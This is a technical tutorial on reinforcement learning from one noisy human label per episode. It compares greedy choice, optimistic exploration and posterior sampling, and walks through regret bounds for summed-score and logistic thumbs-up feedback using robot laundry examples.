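# Optimistic exploration versus reward maximisation when each episode yields one noisy human label

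## The learning problem: one noisy judgement per episode

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by acting, receiving feedback and adjusting how it acts. In the textbook version, the feedback is a number, the reward, which arrives after every action. Many tasks lack such a reward. A person can see whether a robot folded a shirt properly, but can hardly score each movement of its arms. The learner then gets only one judgement per attempt, and some of these judgements will be wrong.

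The learner has to work out what the person wants from these judgements while choosing what to attempt next. It can repeat whatever looks best so far, or try something less familiar because it would learn more from the judgement. Optimistic exploration is one systematic way to choose. The learner assumes that each option has the highest reward consistent with the data so far, then takes the option with the highest assumed reward. Theorists have proved that this works in some settings and is unnecessary in others.

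### States, actions and episodes

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot folding clothes. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the position of the arms and the cloth. An *action* is a command the robot can issue. Cloth slips and bunches, so the same action in the same state can have different results. The *transition* probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. An *episode* is one run of H steps from a starting state, after which the feedback arrives. The *trajectory* τ is the record of states visited and actions taken in the episode. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from either the current state or the whole history so far.

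Real robots learn under roughly these conditions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and derived its reward from one success-or-failure label per episode. The arms take 50 commands a second and the T-shirt task allows 200 seconds, so a single label can cover as many as 10,000 commands. The robot started from human demonstrations, and operators sometimes took over mid-episode, partly to overcome difficulties with exploration. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReCal-VLA*, raised a robot's success rate at folding T-shirts from 58% to 86% with 160 robot episodes, each ending in a binary outcome. This result comes from a single training run tested on 50 folds, and that robot also started from demonstrations. Neither method favours untried movements because their outcomes are uncertain.

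### Three kinds of label

The *trajectory label* is the single noisy judgement given to a whole trajectory. To prove anything, a theorist must assume a rule connecting this label to the hidden reward. Most of the literature uses one of three rules.

Under the **summed score**, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study, every action earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1 and the learner sees only the total:

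Y(τ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)

Each R(s, a) varies randomly around a fixed mean r(s, a), and this variation is the noise. On average, the total is the sum over state-action pairs of each pair's visit count times its mean reward. The list of visit counts is a simple example of a *feature vector* φ(τ), the numbers that represent a trajectory τ in the *reward model*. The reward model is the learner's estimate of the hidden reward.

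The **binary verdict** is a thumbs up (y = 1) or a thumbs down (y = 0). Chatterji and colleagues suppose that a list of weights w, unknown to the learner, gives each trajectory a score w·φ(τ), and that a logistic curve μ turns the score into the probability of a thumbs up:

P(y = 1 | τ) = μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 means a 0.5 probability of a thumbs up, a score of 2 means 0.88, and a score of −2 means 0.12. So a fold that scores 2 still gets a thumbs down about 12 times in 100. The curve flattens at both ends, where nearly all labels agree and each one gives the learner little information. The curvature constant κ measures this effect.

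The **comparison** sets one trajectory against another and records which of them the person prefers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the difference between two scores through the same logistic curve:

P(τ preferred to τ′) = μ(w·φ(τ) − w·φ(τ′))

Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show which of two folds is better but not whether either is good. Chatterji and colleagues describe a single verdict as weaker feedback than a preference. A verdict does seem harder to learn from, but it carries some information about the absolute level of the score, which a preference lacks.

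Some feedback formats fall between a label at every step and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down per episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a grade on several levels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides the episode into segments and labels each one, so per-step and per-trajectory feedback are the two extremes of the same format.

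### Regret

To judge a learner, theorists compare it with one that knew the hidden reward from the start. Write V(π) for the expected reward of an episode under policy π: the expected total when the label is a summed score, the probability of a thumbs up when it is a binary verdict. Let V* be the highest value that any policy reaches, and π_t the policy that the learner plays in episode t. The *regret* after N episodes is the total shortfall:

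Regret(N) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_N))

Regret is a sum over expected values, so a lucky thumbs up for a bad fold does not reduce it. The learner cannot compute its own regret, because V* depends on the reward it does not know.

A learner's performance over time depends on how fast its regret grows with the number of episodes, N. Suppose one learner has a regret of 2√N and another a regret of 0.2N. After 100 episodes, both have a regret of 20. After 10,000 episodes, the first has a regret of 200, or 0.02 per episode, while the second has a regret of 2,000, which is still 0.2 per episode. The first learner's average shortfall is 2/√N, which shrinks towards zero, so on average the policies it plays get closer and closer to the best one. When regret is proportional to N, the average shortfall stays the same however many episodes the learner plays.

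Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, count linear regret as failure and any slower growth as success. This test is coarse, because linear regret with a tiny slope can be lower than √N regret with a large constant over any number of episodes a laboratory could run. At 160 episodes of robot time, the constants matter a great deal.

### Noise and uncertainty

A learner can fall short because the labels are noisy or because its reward model is uncertain, and these problems have different remedies. Repetition reduces the noise. If a robot runs the same trajectory n times, the typical error of the average label shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the extra labels only improve the estimate of that one trajectory's score.

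Suppose an episode consists of two actions, smoothing the cloth and folding a sleeve, and the summed scores of a thousand such episodes average 1.0. Rewards of 0.9 for smoothing and 0.1 for folding fit the data, but so do rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, and another thousand repeats would not distinguish the two models. An episode in which the robot smooths twice would help distinguish them, because the expected total is 1.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. Reducing this kind of uncertainty requires trajectories for which the candidate models predict different totals.

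*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler case, with three options that either succeed or fail. The learner has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. The next outcome of the 400-success option is still just as noisy, but the learner has nothing worthwhile left to learn about that option. The option with five trials has the same average, 0.4, but its true rate might well exceed 0.6. If many episodes remain, the learner should experiment with this third option.

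### Two routes

Two options are enough to show the dilemma. A delivery robot can take route A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or route B, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The robot knows neither probability and starts by trying each route once. The probability that A succeeds and B fails is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

A *greedy* learner follows the policy that is best under its current reward model and gives no credit for uncertainty. If the model consists of raw averages, A now stands at 1 and B at 0, so the robot takes A. Later failures pull A's average down towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because it includes a success. B's average stays at 0 because the robot never tries B again. The robot therefore permanently loses 0.2 per episode, or about 200 deliveries in every thousand. Slivkins and colleagues cite this kind of lock-in as the classic case against greedy choice.

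Averaged over all possible starts, the lock-in alone adds 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 regret per episode, so regret grows linearly. The true figure is somewhat higher because the greedy learner can also get stuck on A when both routes succeed at first and B then fails. B's estimate is then 0.5, while A's stays around 0.6.

An optimistic learner adds a *bonus* to each route's average, which is larger when the estimate is more uncertain. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use √(2 ln t / n), where t is in effect the episode number and n is the number of times the learner has tried that route. The formula comes from a standard inequality: the chance that an average of n results between 0 and 1 falls short of its true mean by a or more is at most e^(−2na²). Substituting the bonus for a makes this bound t⁻⁴, so the average plus the bonus is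 very probably an overestimate.

B's bonus creeps up while the robot stays away, and A's shrinks as the trials accumulate. The case least favourable to B is the one in which A never fails:

| Episode t | Earlier trials of A | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1.48 = 2.48 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 + 1.04 = 2.04 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 |
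| 6 | 4 | 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 | 0 + 1.89 = 1.89 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 + 0.88 = 1.88 | 0 + 1.97 = 1.97 |

In episode 7 the robot goes back to B. Any failure of A on the way lowers A's total, so 7 is the latest possible date; if A fails in episode 3, the robot returns to B in episode 5. (Auer and colleagues count the plays already made instead of numbering the coming one, which also gives episode 7.)

This second chance also adds regret, because the learner keeps returning to the worse route as well. For these two routes, the theorem of Auer and colleagues limits the expected regret over N episodes to about 40 ln N + 0.9. At 1,000 episodes the limit is 277, which is uninformative because a robot that always took route A would have a regret of only 200. At 100,000 episodes the limit is 461, while the greedy learner's expected regret is at least 2,400. The explorer's expected regret may be below these limits,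 but they suggest that the case for exploring depends on long runs.

Greedy choice can sometimes work. Slivkins and colleagues give the example of problems with two options whose expected rewards add up to a known value. If the robot knew that its two success rates summed to 1.4, and A's observed rate settled near 0.6, it could infer that B's rate was about 0.8 without trying B. Greedy choice can also suffice, under some conditions, when a penalty keeps the learner close to a reference policy, the model it started from.

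### Optimism and posterior sampling

The bonus rule is a simple form of *optimism*. In general, the learner keeps a *confidence set*, the set of reward models that contains the true one with a stated probability, and plays the policy that is best under the most favourable model in the set. Little is lost if the policy does well, and if it does badly, the label rules out some of the favourable models. Regret proofs work by limiting how often that can happen. The idea comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and must find the best one while playing. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) asks how a learner that always chose the same machine would know whether another is better. Auer and colleagues trace the use of upper confidence limits to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins, whose limits were hard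 to compute, and to a simpler version that Agrawal introduced in 1995.

*Posterior sampling*, also known as Thompson sampling, is an older method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. Russo and colleagues recount that researchers largely ignored it until recently. The learner holds a probability distribution over reward models, draws one model at random before each episode, and acts as if that model were true. After the unlucky start on the two routes, if all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the rate drawn for B exceeds the rate drawn for A with probability 1/6. Even when the estimate of A's rate has settled at 0.6, the rate drawn for B is higher with probability 0.16 in each episode, so the robot soon tries B again. In the three-option example of Russo and colleagues, the method picks the 600-success option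 with probability 0.82, the barely tried one with probability 0.18, and the 400-success one practically never. A learner that explored by choosing at random would try the 400-success option as often as the barely tried one, although only the latter has a realistic chance of being the best. For K options that succeed or fail, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound on expected regret of order √(KN ln N).

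### From two routes to many steps

A bound that grows with the number of options is not much use when an episode has many steps, because each option is then a whole policy. In a toy problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, a policy that depends only on the state and the step number picks one of 3 actions for each of the 50 combinations of state and step. There are 3⁵⁰ such policies, about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to try each one even once.

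Binary verdicts enlarge the list further. Under a summed score, the reward still to come does not depend on what the robot has already earned, so a policy needs only the current state and the step number. Under a logistic curve, an extra point is worth a lot near the middle and almost nothing at the top, so the best action late in an episode can depend on how well the earlier steps went. As Chatterji and colleagues note, the best policy may then have to use the history.

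The problem is tractable because policies overlap in the state-action pairs they visit. When the score is a sum of rewards, Efroni and colleagues write a policy's value as the sum, over all pairs, of the expected number of visits to the pair times its mean reward. The toy problem then has 30 unknown mean rewards instead of 7 × 10²³ unknown policy values, and a label from one policy improves the estimate for every other policy that visits the same pairs. This is a linear bandit, in which each option is a list of numbers and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them.

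The same sharing makes each label harder to interpret. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter who starts a timer at home and checks it only on arrival, so she learns how long the trip took but not which road delayed her. Efroni and colleagues state formally that, in general, the rewards of the separate steps can't be recovered from their total. Noise also accumulates across steps. The total of 100 independent rewards between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 5 points, while no single step contributes more than 1. The robot sees the result of every action it takes, so each episode gives it H observations of how the cloth moves but only one of what the person wants.

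## Regret guarantees when the label is a summed score

Efroni and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for a learner that sees only the total reward of each episode. They started with the easier case, in which the learner knows the transition probabilities and only has to learn the rewards.

### Recovering rewards from totals

Each label is a noisy equation. If the robot smooths the cloth twice, folds a sleeve once and scores 1.7, then twice the reward for smoothing plus the reward for folding is roughly 1.7. With S states and A actions there are SA unknown mean rewards, and every episode adds one equation. *Least squares*, the standard method for fitting noisy equations, picks the rewards whose predicted totals have the smallest sum of squared errors. Efroni and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared rewards, so that there is a unique answer even when the equations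 leave some rewards undetermined. After t episodes the estimate is

r̂ = M⁻¹ (φ(τ₁)Y₁ + φ(τ₂)Y₂ + … + φ(τ_t)Y_t)

Here φ(τ) is the list of visit counts, Y is the label, and M is a matrix that records which combinations of state-action pairs the learner has tried:

M = λI + φ(τ₁)φ(τ₁)ᵀ + φ(τ₂)φ(τ₂)ᵀ + … + φ(τ_t)φ(τ_t)ᵀ

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The robot with two actions per episode has smoothed once and folded once in each of a thousand episodes and averaged 1.0. With λ = 2, least squares estimates both rewards at 0.50, halfway between the two explanations that fit the data (0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9). If the robot then smooths twice in one episode and scores 1.8, the estimates move to 0.70 for smoothing and 0.30 for folding. Ten such episodes move them to 0.86 and 0.14. If the robot had instead folded twice in one episode and scored 0.2, the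 estimates would also have moved to 0.70 and 0.30, so a poor episode can be as informative as a good one, although it adds more regret.

If the transitions are known, the learner can compute φ_π, the list of expected visit counts under any policy π, before trying that policy. The policy's value is V(π) = φ_π·r, where r is the list of unknown mean rewards. The task therefore becomes the linear bandit of the previous section, with policies as the options.

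Efroni and colleagues depart from the usual linear bandit method by fitting the rewards to the observed visit counts, φ(τ), instead of the expected counts φ_π of the learner's chosen policy. The observed counts explain the label better because the only noise left is in the rewards. They are also available when the learner does not know the transitions and so cannot compute φ_π.

### The optimistic rule

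The matrix M also gives a measure of uncertainty. For any list of visit counts x, define

u(x) = √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

This number is small for combinations that the data pin down and large for those that they do not. After the thousand identical episodes, u is 0.03 for smoothing once and folding once, and 1.00 for smoothing twice. The optimistic learner plays the policy that maximises

φ_π·r̂ + β u(φ_π)

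The first term is the estimated value and the second is the bonus. The confidence radius β converts uncertainty into units of reward:

β = √(¼ SAH ln(10(1 + tH²/λ)/δ)) + √(λSA)

The first part allows for noise, and it contains H because the sum of H independent rewards between 0 and 1 can have a variance of up to H/4. The second part allows for the distortion that the penalty causes. The number δ is the probability of failure the theorist will accept.

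This rule is equivalent to the general method of acting on the most favourable model in a confidence set. The set contains every list of rewards r′ for which the distance √((r′ − r̂)ᵀ M (r′ − r̂)) is at most β. It is an ellipsoid around the estimate, long in the directions the learner has not tested. The highest value of policy π under any model in the ellipsoid is exactly φ_π·r̂ + β u(φ_π).

With δ = 0.05, β is about 5.6 in the folding example. The optimistic value is then 1.2 for smoothing once and folding once, and 6.6 for either smoothing twice or folding twice. Although 6.6 is well above 2, the maximum possible score for two actions, the rule still makes the robot choose the episodes that would distinguish between the two explanations.

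### Why the regret grows only as √N

The proof follows a pattern common to most work on optimism. Suppose that the true rewards lie inside every confidence set, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ/10.

The learner picks the policy and the model that together give the highest value. The best policy combined with the true rewards is one of the candidates, so the optimistic value of the chosen policy π_t is at least V*:

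V* ≤ φ_π·r̂ + β u(φ_π), with π = π_t

Subtracting the true value of the chosen policy, φ_π·r, gives a limit on the regret of that episode:

V* − V(π_t) ≤ φ_π·(r̂ − r) + β u(φ_π)

The true rewards are inside the ellipsoid, so the estimate of any policy π's value is wrong by at most β u(φ_π). If the learner plays π, the episode's regret is therefore at most 2β u(φ_π), twice the bonus, regardless of the best policy's value. The learner can lose a lot in an episode only if its value estimate for the policy it played was very uncertain.

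The remaining step is to show that the learner cannot stay very uncertain for long, using the *elliptical potential lemma*, which tracks the determinant of M. As the determinant grows, the volume of an ellipsoid of fixed radius shrinks. An episode with visit counts x multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(x)². In the folding example, the determinant is 4,004 after the thousand identical episodes. One episode of smoothing twice would raise it to 8,012, while another episode of smoothing once and folding once would raise it by only 0.1%.

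Because no episode has more than H visits, the determinant after N episodes is at most (λ + NH²/SA)^(SA). Its logarithm grows only as SA ln N, so only a few episodes can double the determinant. With λ = H, this limits the sum of u(x)² over all episodes to the order of H·SA·ln N. If the squares of N numbers sum to Q, the numbers sum to at most √(NQ). The uncertainties therefore sum to at most the order of √(SAHN), ignoring logarithmic factors.

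Multiplying by β, which is of order √(SAH), gives the theorem that, with known transitions, the optimistic learner's regret is at most of order SAH√N, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of policies does not appear in the bound.

One step of this argument fails for trajectory labels. The standard lemma sums the uncertainties of the same vectors that are used to update M. Here the bonus depends on the expected counts φ_π, but M is updated with the counts that occurred. Suppose a policy either smooths twice or folds twice in each episode, with equal probability. Its expected counts are one smooth and one fold, but no episode has those counts.

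Efroni and colleagues therefore re-proved the lemma. Because the uncertainty u is convex, u(φ_π) is at most the expected value of u(φ(τ)). The gap between this expectation and the uncertainty of the trajectory that occurs averages zero given the past. Over N episodes these gaps therefore add up to only about √(HN), ignoring logarithms, which is smaller than the main term by a factor of √(SA). The ordinary lemma then applies to the trajectories that occurred.

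### The optimistic policy is hard to find

The theorem assumes that the learner can find the policy with the highest optimistic value. With ordinary rewards, this is easy to do by *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action for each state at the last step, then at the second-to-last step given those choices, and so on back to the start. This method requires the objective to be a sum of separate amounts, one for each step.

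The bonus for an episode is not a sum of bonuses for its actions. In the folding example, smoothing and folding each have an uncertainty of 0.50, so adding them gives 1.00 for any episode of two actions. That is correct for smoothing twice, but smoothing once and folding once has an uncertainty of only 0.03, because the robot has already run that episode a thousand times and its total is well estimated. A bonus for each action would send the robot back to that episode. The uncertainty depends on the combination of actions, so the value of a visit at one step depends on what the robot does at all the others.

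The learner has to maximise a convex function over the set of achievable visit counts. The maximum lies at a corner of this set, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies, of which there can be A to the power SH. If the objective were linear, the learner could reach the best corner by repeatedly moving to a better neighbouring one, but a convex objective can have many corners that are better than all their neighbours and still far from the best. Efroni and colleagues cite the general result that maximising a convex function is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A learner can therefore apply the rule with the better guarantee only to very small problems.

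### Sampling the rewards instead

Posterior sampling avoids this difficulty. Before each episode, the learner adds Gaussian noise with covariance v²M⁻¹ to the estimated rewards, then uses dynamic programming to find the best policy for the perturbed rewards. Both v and β are of order √(SAH).

This works because the noise for different actions is correlated. In the folding example, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.998, so a draw that raises the reward for smoothing by 0.4 lowers the reward for folding by almost exactly 0.4. The total for smoothing once and folding once hardly changes, while the total for smoothing twice rises by 0.8. Each action has its own reward, so dynamic programming applies, but the draws still reflect how uncertain the total is for each combination of actions.

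Using a random draw instead of optimism weakens the guarantee. The draw is sometimes pessimistic, so V* is no longer guaranteed to be below the learner's own forecast. Efroni and colleagues prove that, whatever has happened before, the best policy's value under the draw is at least its true value with probability at least 0.12, provided that the confidence set holds. This is enough to limit the regret, but the learner chooses its policy after seeing the noise, so the proof has to control the noise for all policies at once. A random vector with SA entries has a length of about √(SA) times the size of one entry, and this factor enters the bound. With known transitions, the regret bound is (SA)^{3/2}H√N, compared with SAH√N for optimism.

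If SA = 100, the bound for sampling is 10 times the optimistic bound, and a learner needs 100 times as many episodes to bring it down to the same average regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the optimistic bound after a million episodes is 10% of the highest possible regret. The sampling bound has only just fallen to 100% by then, so it guarantees nothing before that point. These bounds are limits on what theorists can prove, and sampling may do much better in practice, which later simulations test.

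When the transitions are also unknown, Efroni and colleagues combine the two approaches. The learner estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, samples the rewards as before, and adds a bonus of about H/√n to every state-action pair it has visited n times. It can give each pair a separate bonus because it observes each transition directly, rather than inferring it from a total. The sum of estimate, noise and bonus is still an ordinary reward, so dynamic programming can handle it. If SA is at least H, the regret is at most of order S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√N, which is √(SH) times the sampling bound for known transitions.

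The largest remaining computation is drawing the correlated noise, which takes about (SA)³ operations. Efroni and colleagues show that the learner can wait to update M until its determinant has grown by a chosen factor, with little effect on the regret. If that factor is 2, a problem with SA = 100 and H = 5 needs at most about 1,560 updates in a million episodes.

### Later improvements

The 2020 bounds left room for a better dependence on the number of steps, a simpler sampling proof and an extension to larger numbers of states.

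In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du and colleagues remove a factor of √H from the regret bound when the transitions are known. The earlier proof needs this factor because some policies are very uncertain at the start, when u can be as large as √H. Their learner first runs a planned set of episodes, using a method from experimental design to mix policies so that the least-known direction in reward space becomes as well known as possible. After this phase, u is at most 1 for every policy, and the learner follows the optimistic rule.

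With such a design in the folding example, the robot would smooth twice in half of a thousand episodes and fold twice in the other half. It could then estimate the total for smoothing once and folding once exactly as precisely as from a thousand direct trials, and could also estimate each reward separately. Du and colleagues obtain a regret of order SA√(HN) and prove that no learner can do better than order √(SAHN), which is smaller by a factor of √(SA). Their learner still has to solve the hard maximisation problem, and the planned phase adds a regret term that grows as H⁵ but does not depend on the number of episodes.

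*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the sampling argument. ("Aggregate bandit feedback" is another name for the summed score, and an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and transitions.) Before each episode, the learner draws several random perturbations, finds the best policy for each, and plays the one with the highest perturbed value. Each draw is optimistic enough with a probability of at least 1/9, so the chance that 63 independent draws all fail is less than one in a thousand. The highest value is therefore almost always optimistic, and the short regret proof applies again. The number of draws only needs to grow with the logarithm of N.

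This method also covers problems with too many states to list, as long as a known set of d features describes each state-action pair and both rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷N) and does not depend on the number of states. Standard algorithms clip estimated values to between 0 and H. With summed scores, clipping can remove a large positive perturbation at one step but leave the negative perturbation at another step that was meant to cancel it. Cassel and colleagues therefore use much wider limits, symmetric around zero, which preserve the cancellation.

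Many practical systems use *policy optimisation* instead of planning with an estimated reward model. Policy optimisation starts with some policy and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that seem to do better. Efroni and colleagues noted that the simplest version needs only the total reward but can require a number of episodes exponential in H when exploration is difficult. They conjectured that adding a bonus would fix this. Cassel and colleagues later gave the first policy optimisation method with a regret bound for summed scores, though the bound grows faster with H than the one for their planning method.

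Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, assign credit more directly. Policy optimisation normally compares actions by the reward that follows them, which a learner with only a total cannot observe. Their method instead compares actions by the expected total of the whole episode, given that the learner took that action at that point. The two measures differ by the reward earned earlier, which is on average the same for every action if the policy looks only at the current state and step. For the commuter who times only her whole trip, this means comparing the average duration of trips on which she turned left at a junction with that of trips on which she turned right. The time she takes to reach the junction adds noise but does not favour either turn.

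The method keeps a bonus that steers the learner towards states it seldom visits. It also works when the rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode, if an opponent fixes them in advance. Regret then compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight. This would cover a judge whose standards drift, as long as the drift does not depend on the learner's actions.

In this harsher setting, with known transitions, the best possible regret is of order H√(SAN) when the learner sees a reward at every step. Lancewicki and Mansour prove that it is a factor of H larger, H²√(SAN), when the learner sees only the total, and that their method achieves this if SA is at least H². Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of H of them typically varies by about √H, but an opponent can raise or lower all the rewards in an episode together, which moves the total by up to H.

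### One score per episode against a reward at every step

When rewards have independent noise, a learner that sees only one summed score per episode can asymptotically match the regret of one that sees all H rewards, up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for unknown transitions with regret of order √(SAH³N) once N is large enough. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same order for a learner that sees a reward at every step, and describes it as asymptotically optimal. A summed score cannot make the problem easier, because a learner that sees every reward can add them up.

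Regret depends on the expected totals of policies, and individual rewards matter only for predicting those totals. If the robot repeats one trajectory, the average of its totals equals the sum of its average rewards, so seeing the rewards separately would not improve the estimate. Separate rewards help when the learner must predict the total for a new combination of familiar steps. Zhang and colleagues reduce the disadvantage of seeing only totals by using tools from linear bandits to build a tighter confidence set for the rewards, and by guiding exploration with a reference model of the transitions.

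The next table shows how much the bounds have improved. The last column gives the factor multiplying √N for a problem with 25 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds for unknown transitions allow rewards and transition probabilities to differ from step to step. Lancewicki and Mansour convert the bound of Efroni and colleagues to this case by treating each state at each step as a separate state.

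| Method | Transitions | Regret bound | Multiplier of √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, Efroni and colleagues | known | SAH√N | 500 |
| Sampling, Efroni and colleagues | known | (SA)^{3/2}H√N | 5,000 |
| Planned start, then optimism, Du and colleagues | known | SA√(HN) | 224 |
| Sampling with a transition bonus, Efroni and colleagues | unknown | S²A^{3/2}H^{7/2}√N | 1.4 million |
| Policy optimisation, Lancewicki and Mansour | unknown | H³S√(AN) | 6,250 |
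| Asymptotic bound, Zhang and colleagues | unknown | √(SAH³N) | 112 |

The learner may not even need to see its own trajectory. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that receives only the total score for each episode, with no record of the states it visited. The learner then can't run least squares on visit counts, but it can still limit regret growth to √N, the best possible rate in the number of episodes N.

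These comparisons are asymptotic. Regret bounds usually contain further terms that grow slowly or not at all with N but dominate until N is large. A research summary on the University of Cambridge's mathematics pages calls this the burn-in cost and describes it as enormous for many algorithms that are optimal in the long run. For example, Lancewicki and Mansour's bound for unknown transitions has a second term of order H⁴S³A, which is about 39 million for the problem in the table. A learner can lose at most 5 points per episode, so the bound is uninformative for at least the first 7.8 million episodes.

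According to the Cambridge summary, a modified algorithm for learners that see a reward at every step matches the best possible rate at every sample size, with no burn-in. Zhang and colleagues' result for summed scores is asymptotic. It settles how the two kinds of feedback compare after very many episodes, but a laboratory with a few hundred episodes of robot time could still gain a great deal from a reward at every step.

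## Regret guarantees when the label is a thumbs up or down

A learner cannot use least squares to recover rewards from a thumbs up or down, because the label is not a noisy sum of those rewards. Efroni and colleagues posed the open problem of designing an algorithm that can learn when the label depends on a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. Chatterji and colleagues solved it for the logistic function μ.

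Their learner knows the feature vector φ(τ) of every trajectory but not the weight vector w. They assume that each feature vector has length at most 1 and that w has length at most B, a known number, so every score w·φ(τ) lies between −B and B. If B = 1, the probability of a thumbs up is always between 0.27 and 0.73.

### Estimating the weights

The learner uses *maximum likelihood*, which means that it picks the weights under which the verdicts so far would have been most probable. In practice it minimises

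L(w) = −Σ [y ln μ(w·φ(τ)) + (1 − y) ln(1 − μ(w·φ(τ)))] + ½‖w‖²

where the sum runs over all past episodes and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The last term is a penalty on large weights. To see why the learner needs it, take a single feature that always equals 1, and suppose that the first three verdicts are all thumbs up. Without the penalty, a larger weight always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite and the predicted probability of a thumbs up is 1. With the penalty the estimate is 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. No closed formula gives the minimum, as one does for least squares, but L has only one minimum and standard numerical methods find it quickly.

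The *design matrix* is the matrix M of the previous section with the curvature constant κ in place of λ:

Σ_t = κI + φ(τ₁)φ(τ₁)ᵀ + … + φ(τ_{t−1})φ(τ_{t−1})ᵀ

The uncertainty is again u(τ) = √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ(τ)).

### The curvature constant

The constant κ is the largest value of 1/μ′(z) over the allowed scores, where μ′(z) is the slope of the logistic curve at score z. A little algebra gives

1/μ′(z) = e^z + e^(−z) + 2

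This is 4 at a score of 0, where the curve is steepest, and 150 at a score of 5. For B = 1, κ can be as large as 5.09. (Chatterji and colleagues state an upper limit of e^B, or 2.72, which is slightly too low.)

The slope determines how many labels the learner needs. To distinguish a score of z from a score of z + ε, the learner must detect a difference of about μ′(z)ε in the probability of a thumbs up. One label has a variance of μ(z)(1 − μ(z)), which equals μ′(z) for the logistic curve, so the average of n labels has a typical error of √(μ′(z)/n). That error shrinks to the size of the difference when n is about 1/(μ′(z)ε²). For ε = 0.5, this takes 16 labels near a score of 0 but about 600 near a score of 5, where 99.3% of labels are thumbs up.

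The regret bound below is polynomial in κ, but it contains a factor of √κ that can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For example, if each step can add or subtract one point, the scores of an H-step episode range from −H to H, and √κ is about 12 for 5 steps, 148 for 10 steps and 22,000 for 20 steps.

Where the curve is flat, a wrong score hardly changes the probability of a thumbs up, so the mistake adds little regret if regret is measured in thumbs up. The worst-case factor may therefore overstate the difficulty.

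### Why the best policy may depend on history

Suppose the judge marks the robot down for dropping the shirt, even if the robot picks it up again. Before the last step, the arms and cloth are in the same position whether or not the robot dropped the shirt, so the state is the same. The running score is +2 if the robot has handled the shirt well and −2 if it has dropped it. The robot can finish with a plain fold, which adds 0, or try a neater fold, which adds 2 or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

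| Running score | Plain fold | Neater fold |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | μ(2) = 0.88 | ½μ(4) + ½μ(0) = 0.74 |
| −2 | μ(−2) = 0.12 | ½μ(0) + ½μ(−4) = 0.26 |

The robot should play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind. If both histories are equally common, this policy earns a thumbs up in 57% of episodes. A policy that looks only at the current state earns one in exactly 50%, whichever fold it chooses. Chatterji and colleagues measure regret against the best policy of any kind, so the regret of a learner that ignored history here would grow linearly, by 0.07 per episode.

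### Two bonuses

The learner is uncertain about the reward and about the transitions, and has a bonus for each.

The reward bonus comes from a result on logistic bandits by Russac and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every episode and for every trajectory, the estimated probability of a thumbs up is wrong by at most √κ β_t u(τ), where

β_t = (1 + B + ρ(√(1 + B) + ρ))^{3/2}

ρ = d ln(4 + 4t/d) + 2 ln(N/δ) + ½

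Here d is the number of features. Chatterji and colleagues chose this result because it applies directly to the weights that minimise L. Earlier results required the learner to first move the estimate back inside the allowed range, which can be hard to compute.

The transition bonus for a state-action pair that the learner has tried n times is

ξ(s, a) = min{2, 4√(Λ/n)}, where Λ = ln(6(SAH)^H (8NH²)^S ln(n)/δ)

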